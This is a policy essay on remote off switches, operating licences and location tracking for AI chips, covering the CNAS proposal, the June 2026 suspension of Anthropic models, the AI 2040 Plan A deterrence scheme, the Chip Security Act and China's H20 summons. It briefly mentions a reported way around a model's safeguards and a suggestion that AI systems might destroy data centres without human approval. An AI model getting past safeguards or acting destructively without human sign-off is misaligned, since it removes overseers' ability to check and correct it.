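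Whoever signs the licence renewals can threaten every user, because a chip stops working unless its licence is renewed. The signer can disable chips by withholding renewals, without breaking into a data centre or getting a command through to it. The owner may not be able to tell a deliberate refusal from a fault at the licensing office, which would let a government apply pressure and deny it.

The length of the licence determines how much warning the owner gets. If licences last thirty days and expire on staggered dates, refusing to renew them stops about a thirtieth of the chips each day, and all of them by day thirty. In that time the owner can negotiate, or move its most important work to the chips whose licences expire last. If licences last one day, all the chips stop within a day.

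The signer can also refuse to renew the licence for one serial number, company or country, or renew it only for owners who accept a new condition. The conditions can change after the sale, because the same module can require up-to-date firmware as well as a current licence.

### What became of the 2024 proposal

In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an influential version of this design in *Secure, Governable Chips*. The report proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip, with licence keys that come from the manufacturer or a regulator. The immediate purpose was to enforce American export controls, which smugglers were evading. Verifying international agreements was a later application. CNAS wanted the White House to set up a working group to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled AI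 chips, and suggested easier access to foreign markets as a reward for chip companies that cooperated.

CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make the module secure enough. Existing security features can already provide much of what it needs, but their designers did not plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Until the module can resist such an attacker, a licence will constrain a law-abiding bank in Frankfurt more than a government with its own chip laboratories.

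CNAS also pointed out that once the features are mandatory in the most powerful chips, "they need not be used immediately". The advantage of an inactive feature is that the switch would be ready when a threat appeared. But a foreign owner, like the data centre in Malaysia, would depend on the key's holder from the day the chips arrived.

Parts of the proposal have since developed separately. In Congress, the Chip Security Act took up location reporting for chips. Research on treaties has moved towards equipment that cannot stop anything. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, finds that verifying rules for data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes combines narrow-purpose verification hardware with a neutral data centre like the one in Harack's sketch. A July 2026 plan revived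 the licence and gives each country's key to its rival.

### Why the switch would first belong to one state

Kellerman estimates in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that Nvidia alone has between 70% and 95% of the world market for designing AI chips. A licensing system built before any treaty would therefore probably start with Nvidia and a few other American companies. No international body would exist to hold the signing key, so a company subject to American law would hold it. Even if everyone involved intended the remote off switch for a future agreement, the US government could control it until then, and an agreement might never come. If negotiations did begin, the US could ask for concessions in return for giving up that control.

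Kellerman objects that the ability to track and disable chips would transfer enormous power to the United States. He draws on "weaponized interdependence", a concept that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced in 2019. International networks for money, data and goods often depend on a few central hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and cut others off. This works as coercion only when the target has no comparable hub with which to retaliate.

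In 2019 the US government restricted American sales to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, but Huawei could still buy chips from factories in Taiwan and elsewhere that relied on American software and equipment. In August 2020 the government extended its rules to chips made abroad with American software or technology, so foreign suppliers had to choose between selling to Huawei and keeping their American tools. They dropped Huawei, whose revenue fell by almost 29% the following year.

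American companies had become indispensable to that network, and the US government later used their position as leverage, though it had not designed the network as a weapon. But the rule applied only to new supplies, so Huawei's existing phones and network equipment kept working and the company had time to find other suppliers. By 2023 it was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China. A rule enforced through operating licences would also have affected equipment that customers already owned.

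Allies have similar worries. The F-35, an American fighter aircraft that many allied air forces fly, has no secret kill switch, but rumours of one spread in Europe. Kellerman recounts that a former US defence official told Farrell and Newman that the aircraft does need maintenance, software updates and intelligence that Washington can block. If dependence on updates alarmed European governments, a licence that expires every month would alarm them more.

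Castro also argues that the United States would lend legitimacy to remote disabling by demanding it in exported chips. American officials have warned that China might remotely disable cranes in US ports or cars on US roads, and Castro says they would be outraged if a foreign government put such a mechanism into computers that Americans use. If the United States builds a remote switch before there is an agreement, China could do the same in the products it dominates, with no treaty governing either switch.

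### The June 2026 suspensions

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the method it had reviewed exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

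Anthropic could not reliably tell users' nationalities in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The models stayed off for most of June. Mythos 5 returned for a group of trusted partners on 26 June, and the government lifted the controls completely on 30 June, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the office of Senator Mark Warner. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

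The government needed no new law for this. It did not publish the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately send a company a letter saying that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department had fairly regularly sent such letters to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the June order was unprecedentedly broad because it barred every foreigner in the world from a previously unrestricted product.

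If the Commerce Department can write such a letter to a company that runs a model, it could probably write one to a company that signs chip licences. Nvidia could then keep a promise to renew every licence only as long as the government let it. The episode also shows that a narrow order can have wide effects. A licensing office would know the chips' serial numbers but not the nationality of the people who use a data centre. If it were ordered to cut off certain users, it might have to disable every chip in the data centre, just as Anthropic had to stop its whole service.

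But the suspensions are weak evidence on whether anyone can switch off chips, because Anthropic's models ran on computers that the company and its partners controlled. LBC reported that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", which Amazon could do from its own systems. No chip in a customer's data centre stopped working. Current law also gives the US government no practical way to stop chips that are already abroad, because it cannot order a company to use a function that does not exist. An operating licence would remove that obstacle and make a chip that a customer owns as easy to cut off as a model the customer rents.

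The order was not coercion in the usual sense either. The US government made no public demand of any other country, it addressed the order to an American firm, and Anthropic's other models remained available. The order is better evidence of how suddenly officials can act, and with how little public explanation, than of what they want from foreign governments.

### Would a switch add much to export controls?

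Washington already decides who may buy advanced chips, so defenders of operating licences are partly right if they argue that a switch would give it little new power. But a switch would also let it disable chips that a country already has. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year and a country with 10% of it comes under an embargo. The country's share falls to 5% after one year and 2.5% after two, but it can still run every model it ran before. If its chips need thirty-day licences and Washington refuses to renew them, its share falls to zero within a month, which can shut down hospitals, banks and ministries that have come to rely on AI.

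The reply is stronger for buyers who would otherwise get no chips. CNAS argued that controls inside the chip could replace broad sales bans with narrower rules about who uses a chip and for what. A company in a country with a smuggling problem might gladly accept a licence if it could not buy the chips otherwise. A buyer in Germany or Japan can already purchase chips without a licence, so the licence only adds risk.

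Self-interest might also restrain Washington, because switching off one customer's chips, or threatening to, would give every other customer a reason to look elsewhere. Castro warned that the mechanisms would make American chips less competitive without adding any value for customers. After the June suspensions, Warner and four other Democratic senators argued that foreign customers and allies would hedge by adopting Chinese models, and noted that the share price of one Chinese AI lab on a US trade blacklist had roughly doubled. However, the senators belong to the opposition, and the share price reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' behavior.

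Buyers would need years to switch to other sources of chips, though. The European Union set out to raise its share of world chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030, and Kellerman cites estimates that it will reach only 11.7%. A threat can therefore succeed long before buyers have switched. Lost export sales also matter less to a government as the stakes rise. Few governments would sacrifice a leading export industry to win a tariff dispute, but one might do so in a war over Taiwan. Kellerman thinks the US government could plausibly direct companies to disable chips remotely in wartime.

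China is likely to be the first country to escape the threat of remote disabling. Kellerman accepts that American leverage would fade if China built its own alternatives, which it has begun to do. Remote disabling would then most affect countries such as India or Malaysia, which depend on imported chips and are not part of the rivalry that an AI agreement is meant to calm.

### A switch in both hands

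If it is dangerous for only one state to hold a switch, perhaps each side could hold one over the other. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the *AI 2027* forecast, published the most detailed version of this idea in its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

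Under Plan A, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, declare where existing ones are, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides audit. Both countries keep building computing power during the slowdown in AI development. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, calculates from the plan's figures that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033. If the deal then collapsed, a race to superintelligence would go roughly 25 times faster than if it had started in 2030. The plan therefore needs a way to remove the extra computing power in a crisis. Its designers call this "mutually assured compute destruction".

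Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, describes two ways to give the United States and China power over each other's chips in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. American chips would work only while they received codes from China, and Chinese chips only while they received codes from the United States. In case someone found a way around the codes, each country would also build its new data centres within the other's reach, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. A rival could seize them there with less risk of a world war than by firing missiles at buildings near Washington or Beijing.

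Kokotajlo does not want governments to threaten to disable each other's computers over a tariff or a failed trade deal. His safeguard is that a government that stops its rival's data centres must expect to lose its own, so it will act only to prevent something worse.

Let L be what a government loses if its own data centres stop, and let T be what it stands to gain in an ordinary dispute. Let H be the harm that it fears from a dangerous AI project on the other side, and p the chance that the fear is justified. The switch is useless for blackmail in ordinary disputes, but usable against a real danger, if

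T < L < pH.

Suppose that T = 5, L = 30 and H = 100. No government will sacrifice 30 to gain 5, so the threat over tariffs is not credible. It will act against a dangerous project if it is more than 30% sure the project is dangerous. But Kokotajlo expects L to grow as economies come to depend on AI. If L rises to 70, the government has to be more than 70% sure, and evidence about an unfamiliar AI system will rarely be that clear. These numbers are only illustrative, but a large loss that deters a government from blackmail also deters it from acting against a cheat.

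Davidson considers this the plan's most worrying weakness. Fear of retaliation makes nuclear deterrence work by stopping countries from launching their missiles, but under Plan A it would stop them from punishing violations, which the plan depends on. Punishment would certainly have an enormous economic cost, and its benefit would be disputed. Kokotajlo concedes that other countries might not dare to punish the United States if it pressed ahead with a project that was probably safe. He replies that the world would still have gained several years of slower progress, and that the countries would have held back only because the danger did not look overwhelming.

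The shared switch therefore looks better as a protection against coercion than as a means of enforcement, but the protection has gaps. A government would lose far less by withholding codes for a day than by destroying a data centre, and withholding codes is reversible. L could be small enough for a government to use a one-day halt in a trade dispute, and its rival could respond with a two-day halt. Kokotajlo's argument about cost applies better to the data centres in Mongolia and Canada than to the codes.

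The losses might also be unequal. By 2040 the plan gives the United States 35% of the world's computing power, China 20% and everyone else 45%. Each country also keeps a reserve, at its level from before the deal, that its rival cannot disable. The United States holds 80% of these reserves and China 8%. Davidson's figures imply that if both sides used their switches, America's advantage over China would rise from less than 2:1 to 10:1. Beijing would have good reason to question whether the switches threatened both sides equally. But the country whose economy relied less on AI would suffer less from a halt, so it could more easily threaten to cause one.

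Cheating could remove the balance. Davidson points out that a country planning to break the deal might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its own chips. It would be well placed to do so because its own engineers designed the chips. It could then shut down its rival's computers without losing its own.

### False alarms and third countries

Missile warning systems look for launches, which are physical events, but a violation of Plan A might be a few lines in a research log that experts interpret differently. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that deliberately vulnerable data centres could encourage a pre-emptive strike, or rapid destruction during a false alarm. Nuclear powers can wait because some of their weapons, such as those on submarines, will survive an attack. Because the data centres would not survive one, a government that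 expected to lose them would be tempted to act first.

The need for speed makes this worse. Davidson warns that taking several days to detect or respond to a violation could be fatal, because the race might already be over. Thirty-day licences would be useless for that purpose, so the chips would need new codes every day or even every hour. A damaged cable or a fault in a Chinese government office could then halt American data centres. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems might carry out the destruction without human approval. This would prevent delays by hesitant governments, but it would also remove time they could use to discover that an alarm is false.

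It is unclear what role countries other than the two rivals would play in the plan. Friedman complains that it treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of sovereign states. Kokotajlo answers that other countries could take their place, and that many would welcome the money and influence. He also acknowledges that host countries would gain the power to destroy the data centres, and expects difficult negotiations over who gets that power. Davidson adds that if Europe caught up in AI, some of its data centres might lie within China's reach and others within America's. America would then have to rely on China to stop part of a European project.

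Deterrence also protects only those who can retaliate. If the United States and China held the codes for India's chips and India held none for theirs, either could threaten India with little risk to itself. One answer would be a switch that cannot be used against anyone in particular. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a version that would disable either all chips or none.

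Plan A also gives little support to shipping a remote off switch before there is an agreement. In the scenario, the deal comes first, and each side can then disable the other's new chips. If an American company shipped licensed chips today, the key would stay in the United States, and China would have no comparable way to respond. Monitoring can go ahead separately because it does not require the power to turn data centres off. A contributor to the plan writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the technology to monitor data centres could be ready in one to two years.

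## What does location checking for export control show?

Location verification is the form of monitoring closest to wide use, and the United States is pursuing it without an international agreement. Members of Congress want to know where exported chips end up because smugglers get around American export controls. Engineers have built prototypes of ping-based location verification, and Nvidia has announced that it will require some customers abroad to use a simpler tracking tool. Chip tracking is therefore the closest real example of one side building verification technology early and for its own purposes, though it is evidence only about verifying location.

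### What a ping can prove

Ping-based location verification turns the time a chip takes to answer into a limit on its distance from the server. If the round trip takes t seconds and the signal travels at v kilometres a second, the distance d satisfies

d ≤ v × t ÷ 2.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This limit assumes that the signal stays in fibre all the way. At the speed of light in empty space, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. Cable detours and the time the chip takes to sign both lengthen the round trip, so the real distance is usually well below the limit.

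Delays can only make a chip look farther away, so whoever runs the servers can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, or use several servers and see where their circles overlap.

How useful a location check is depends on geography. Suppose a server in Singapore checks a chip in a data centre across the strait in Malaysia. Even a reply after 10 milliseconds rules out the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. Hanoi, however, is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China. CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 kilometres) in *The Chip Security Act*. Proving that a chip is that close to a server requires a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, so every large group of chips would need a server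 nearby.

A circle with a radius of 80 kilometres covers about 20,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Slovenia. The check can show that a chip is in the right country, but not which building it is in or whether a customer in Shanghai is renting it.

A chip in a crate, or in a data centre with no internet connection, cannot respond to a location check, so a missing response gives investigators a reason to look but does not prove smuggling. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports tracking, concedes in *The Chip Security Act* that checks relying on software are also easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware would be. It still expects the method to deter large smuggling projects, which would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips.

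### The Georgetown comparison

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of ways to locate exported chips. Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*.

The interview opens with an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. This number is very uncertain. Indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum, and researchers use statistical models to estimate the rest. Feldgoise notes that it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of the trade is hidden. The true total is twice what investigators have found if 50% is hidden, and ten times as much if 90% is.

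Smuggling is easy partly because American companies design most of these chips but have them made abroad, out of reach of American police. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) argues that Nvidia grew rich without knowing where its chips went. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has too few staff to track every chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says the bureau was struggling in July 2026 even with its existing methods, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology.

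Feldgoise and his colleagues compared five kinds of method:

- physical inspections;
- mail-in inspections;
- video inspections;
- inventory management tools, which keep track of an owner's chips;
- geolocation, which can use satellite positioning, the networks a chip connects to, or the timing of pings.

Each method was judged on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some were also hard to verify or not accurate enough.

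To choose between pings and physical inspections, the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect in each one. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. However, the scenarios all share one model, so they are not independent tests. The result also concerns only value for money, and a method that finds more chips per dollar can still miss most of the chips that smugglers take.

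Feldgoise says that ping-based checks have "serious limitations" that reduce their usefulness. Smugglers would have to spend money to get around them, which might deter some, but nobody can know how many. He doesn't expect any enforcement to stop smuggling completely, and thinks the realistic aim is to detect and disrupt the large rings. CSET's summary page, *Export Controls*, recommends combining pings with a small number of physical inspections. Inspectors would use the pings to decide where to go, then find out what had happened there.

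### How the Chip Security Act reached the defence bill

Congress has been working on a chip-tracking law for a year and a half. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the House on 15 May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Senate version would require advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion.

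By August 2025 Huizenga had drafted an amendment to attach the bill to other legislation, apparently the previous year's defence bill. U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) opens by stating that the world's AI should be built on American technology, to advance the foreign policy and security aims of the United States and its allies. The bill did not become law that year.

The Chip Security Act gained momentum in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, while the bill tracker in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records 42 votes to none. The House Foreign Affairs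 Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes its chairman, Brian Mast, as saying, "This is about winning the AI Arms Race." On 1 May, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the government $12 million through 2031, if Congress provided the money.

Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the new defence bill in June, and by July there was a move to add this measure and two others on chips to that bill. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Chow (2026) reported China's objection in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

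Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person whose approval they needed, and he gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The same day, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he had earlier claimed there was no evidence of diversion. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure in the final text is very likely to become law.

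House Republicans then published the text, U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December. It is not yet clear whether it includes the Chip Security Act. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a Russian news agency's account of the text, describes two restrictions. Shipments of the relevant chips to China and Macau may not exceed half of shipments to customers in the United States, and the Commerce Department must refuse licences to export the most advanced chips to companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The account does not mention location checks. Congressional leaders had agreed to include them a few days earlier, but the wording may have changed since then.

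### What the Act would require

Huizenga's June version, U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on every covered AI chip that goes abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect.

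The department could accept several mechanisms and vary them by region and by company:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations from an American-headquartered company, or another the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips, with American companies having to show continuous and secure control over them;
- ping-based location verification through trusted servers.

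A data centre that keeps its machines off the internet could therefore choose audits. This flexibility answers one industry objection but allows weak checks. Writing as a layperson about the March text, Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can prepare. The CSET team would let companies use any method that meets its four criteria, a stricter test than the June text contains.

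The June text also states that nothing in it should "be construed to direct" the department to take certain steps. These include requiring a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), and requiring location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

CAIS Action Fund overstates the Act when it says that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. A law that does not direct an official to do something may still allow it, and the June text does not limit the department's other powers under export-control law. The Act could also be read as authorising only mechanisms for detecting diversion, so that a kill switch would need another legal basis. Both readings are plausible, and a foreign buyer will notice that the drafters could easily have written a plain prohibition.

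The same advocates reassure buyers that companies will hold the location data and notify the government only when they find credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But the June text allows the department to check the location and ownership of any exported chip, keep a record of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information for that record. So even if companies run the pings, the US government could end up with a worldwide register of American AI chips.

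### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account.

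Foster's account is weak evidence on its own, because he wants the bill to pass, Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the story. But CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia's statement that location verification in software is "technically feasible to develop", and points to working prototypes on the company's H100 chips. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips are in.

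Much of the argument arises because people use "feasible" to mean different things. A single chip can clearly answer a timed ping. It is still unknown whether millions of chips in dozens of countries can do so without many false alarms, or how well the software would withstand a determined smuggler. Trade associations want developers to validate the technology at global scale before the law takes effect. CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. The complaint is fair, but a smaller trial on tens of thousands of chips with willing owners would measure false alarms before anyone depended on the results.

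Critics also object to the commercial and security effects. Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the bill was not a viable solution and risked doing more harm than good. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, warned in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that mandatory tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American supremacy in AI. Trade groups fear that foreign customers will buy elsewhere.

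Supporters, by contrast, expect location tracking to allow more exports. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that without tracking the government has to choose between blocking sales to whole regions and accepting smuggling, but that it can approve more exports if it can locate the chips. The June text also calls for advice on loosening export controls for chips with security mechanisms. As with operating licences, accepting tracking in return for access would appeal mainly to buyers who could not otherwise get the chips.

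On 30 November 2026, before the law required it, Nvidia announced that it would make "neoclouds" (smaller companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for audits by the US government. Fleet Intelligence seems closest to the inventory tools that CSET judged insufficiently secure, so it will probably be better at catching careless owners than professional smugglers.

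### Could a later law widen the function?

Nvidia has already changed the purpose of Fleet Intelligence without any new law. It launched the software as a convenience for customers, but within a year it required some of them to use it and made it a source of evidence for American auditors. Customers who welcomed a tool for managing their own chips may not have wanted one that reports on them, even if the software is much the same.

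The June version of the Act would let the Commerce Department add requirements later without returning to Congress. Two years after enactment, and annually for three more years, the department would assess whether to improve the mechanisms. It would have to examine ways of preventing tampering, and could also examine ways of preventing "unauthorized use", which goes beyond locating chips. After each assessment it would have up to two years to impose the improvements it considered appropriate, so if the Act became law in December 2026, the department could add requirements as late as 2033. It would have to give priority to reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity, and could waive the rules if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

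Some proposals already go beyond checking where chips are. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested that regulators might one day lock or slow chips in restricted places, once chips had the necessary mechanisms. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists location checks alongside measures that would make a chip less useful in a forbidden region or for a forbidden purpose. It recommends introducing these mechanisms in stages, because some are nearly ready and others need years of research. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce stricter legislation in the new year that would require operating licences for advanced chips.

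Software that only answers pings cannot switch off a chip. To add that ability, the manufacturer would have to supply different firmware or new hardware, and chip owners would have a chance to object. But a tracking system would make the change easier. A licensing office needs to know which chips exist, where they are and who uses them, and the register in the June text would contain this information. It also needs chips to report regularly through a channel that owners are used to keeping open. Once Congress has paid for the register and the servers, adding operating licences will look like a small, cheap step.

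None of this makes the step inevitable. Industry pressure has already changed the bill. Rehman thinks it lengthened the deadlines, and the sponsors added the language on kill switches. Nvidia would fight a licence harder than a ping, because a licence would threaten its sales more. A ping in use today reveals only a chip's location, but the chip's owner cannot be sure what the next required update will do.

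### What could an agreement take over?

An international agreement could reuse most of the engineering, because a ping works the same way whether the Commerce Department or an international inspectorate owns the server. Export control would also show things that laboratory tests can't, such as how often chips that haven't been diverted fail to respond, how many servers a region needs, and what inspectors find when they follow up an alarm. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that investing in verification now can improve the prospects for later agreements by reducing costs and security concerns. Chip tracking supports the claim about costs, but it does less to address a Chinese official's security concerns, because the United States designs the system, chooses the servers and keeps the register.

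Export control also differs in purpose from an agreement. It requires knowing whether a chip has reached a country where it should not be, and a wide circle is often enough for that. Under an agreement, China would be allowed a declared number of chips, and the other side would want to know that they stayed in the data centres that inspectors visit. A circle the size of Slovenia is too large to show that. The servers would have to be in or near Chinese data centres, with Beijing's consent, and seals or inspectors would have to confirm what the location checks could not. The June text also exempts every chip inside the United States, but an agreement would have to cover those chips, which are the ones China would most want to check.

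The Act also would not help with the chips that China makes itself, because it would not create a register of Huawei's chips or keys for checking their replies.

False alarms would also matter more under an agreement. A check on two million chips might flag 80% of the misplaced ones and, by mistake, 1% of the rest. If smugglers had diverted 2% of the chips, the check would flag 32,000 diverted chips and 19,600 others, so about 62% of the alarms would be real. If the parties to an agreement mostly obeyed it and only 0.1% of the chips were misplaced, the check would flag 1,600 misplaced chips and 19,980 others, so only about 7% of the alarms would be real.

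These rates are invented, and in practice alarms would come in clusters, because a broken cable disconnects a whole data centre at once. But in general, the better the parties behave, the larger the share of alarms that are false. In export control, a false alarm means an inspector makes an unnecessary trip to Johor. Between the United States and China, it could lead one side to accuse the other of cheating, so they would need agreed rules for resolving alarms quietly before either side acted on them. A national enforcement agency has no reason to develop such rules with the country it is trying to keep chips away from.

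## Does one side's preparation make the other trust it less?

The United States is building its chip-tracking system without China and partly against it. In July 2025, when chip tracking was still only a bill in Congress, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether anyone abroad could locate its chips or switch them off. This is the clearest case so far of one side's preparations alarming the other. But China was also trying to build up its own chip industry, so it might have turned away from American chips even if it had not been alarmed.

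### Why a state might assume the worst

A location check could help verify a treaty or help an intelligence agency map a rival's data centres. An off switch could enforce a treaty or cripple an economy. The circuit is the same in either case, so even a buyer who finds and understands it learns only what the seller could do. The buyer can only guess at the seller's intentions, which may change after the sale.

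Suppose the Chinese government puts the chance that an American chip contains a hostile function at q, and the harm from that function at H. Let b be the advantage of the American chip over the best Chinese one, and let m be what the government gains by saving the sale for a Chinese manufacturer. It will let companies buy the American chip only if

b > m + qH.

Suppose b = 12, q = 10% and H = 100, all invented numbers. If m = 0, the government allows the purchase, because 12 is more than 10. If m = 5, it refuses, because 12 is less than 15. Neither suspicion nor industrial policy alone would have stopped the sale, but together they do. As Chinese chips improve, b falls, and less suspicion is enough to make the government refuse.

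A promise from the seller hardly changes q, because a seller with something to hide would make the same promise, but an inspection can change it. Suppose Chinese engineers take the chip apart, and they clear 95% of honest designs but also 30% of hostile ones. Out of 1,000 designs, 100 of them hostile, they would clear 855 honest ones and 30 hostile ones. A pass would therefore cut the suspicion from 10% to about 3.4%, and the government would allow the purchase even with m = 5. It is uncertain whether engineers could do that well on a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

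### The H20 summons

The American proposals came first. The Chip Security Act reached Congress in May 2025, and according to a press report in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches. The Trump administration had blocked Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April, but let sales resume in mid-July. Nvidia had designed the H20 specifically for Chinese customers, to comply with American export rules.

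On 31 July, about two weeks after that decision, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company and demanded an explanation of "backdoor security risks" in the H20. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. The regulator justified its demand by saying that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have mature tracking and location, and remote shutdown technologies" (TRT World, 2025).

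The English versions differ on this second point. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the experts reveal that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and shutting down chips are already mature, which could mean only that the company knows how to build them. According to Caixin's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025), the experts said the functions are built into the H20. The regulator published no technical evidence for either version and did not name the experts. But American researchers had written about the possibility of such functions, including in CNAS's 2024 proposal for operating licences.

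Nvidia denied the charge at once. In CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, a spokesperson says its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". On 5 August the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* on NVIDIA's blog. The post argues that Nvidia's chips do not have kill switches and should not have them, so Reber was writing for American lawmakers as much as for Chinese customers.

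Reber mainly argues that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure that hackers would eventually find. His example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 while keeping a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and users trusted it less simply because the government could get access. Reber compares a hard-wired switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, but he accepts tracking and monitoring software that customers choose and control.

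The argument is strong against secret functions and remote disabling, but weaker against a location check the owner knows about or a workload proof whose design both governments have examined. Nvidia also has an interest in selling chips to China and avoiding new American rules. Its distinction between optional software and imposed controls is less reassuring now that it requires some foreign customers to run its Fleet Intelligence software.

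The denial did not restore sales. In August 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September the regulator told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, but the Chinese government held back most purchases.

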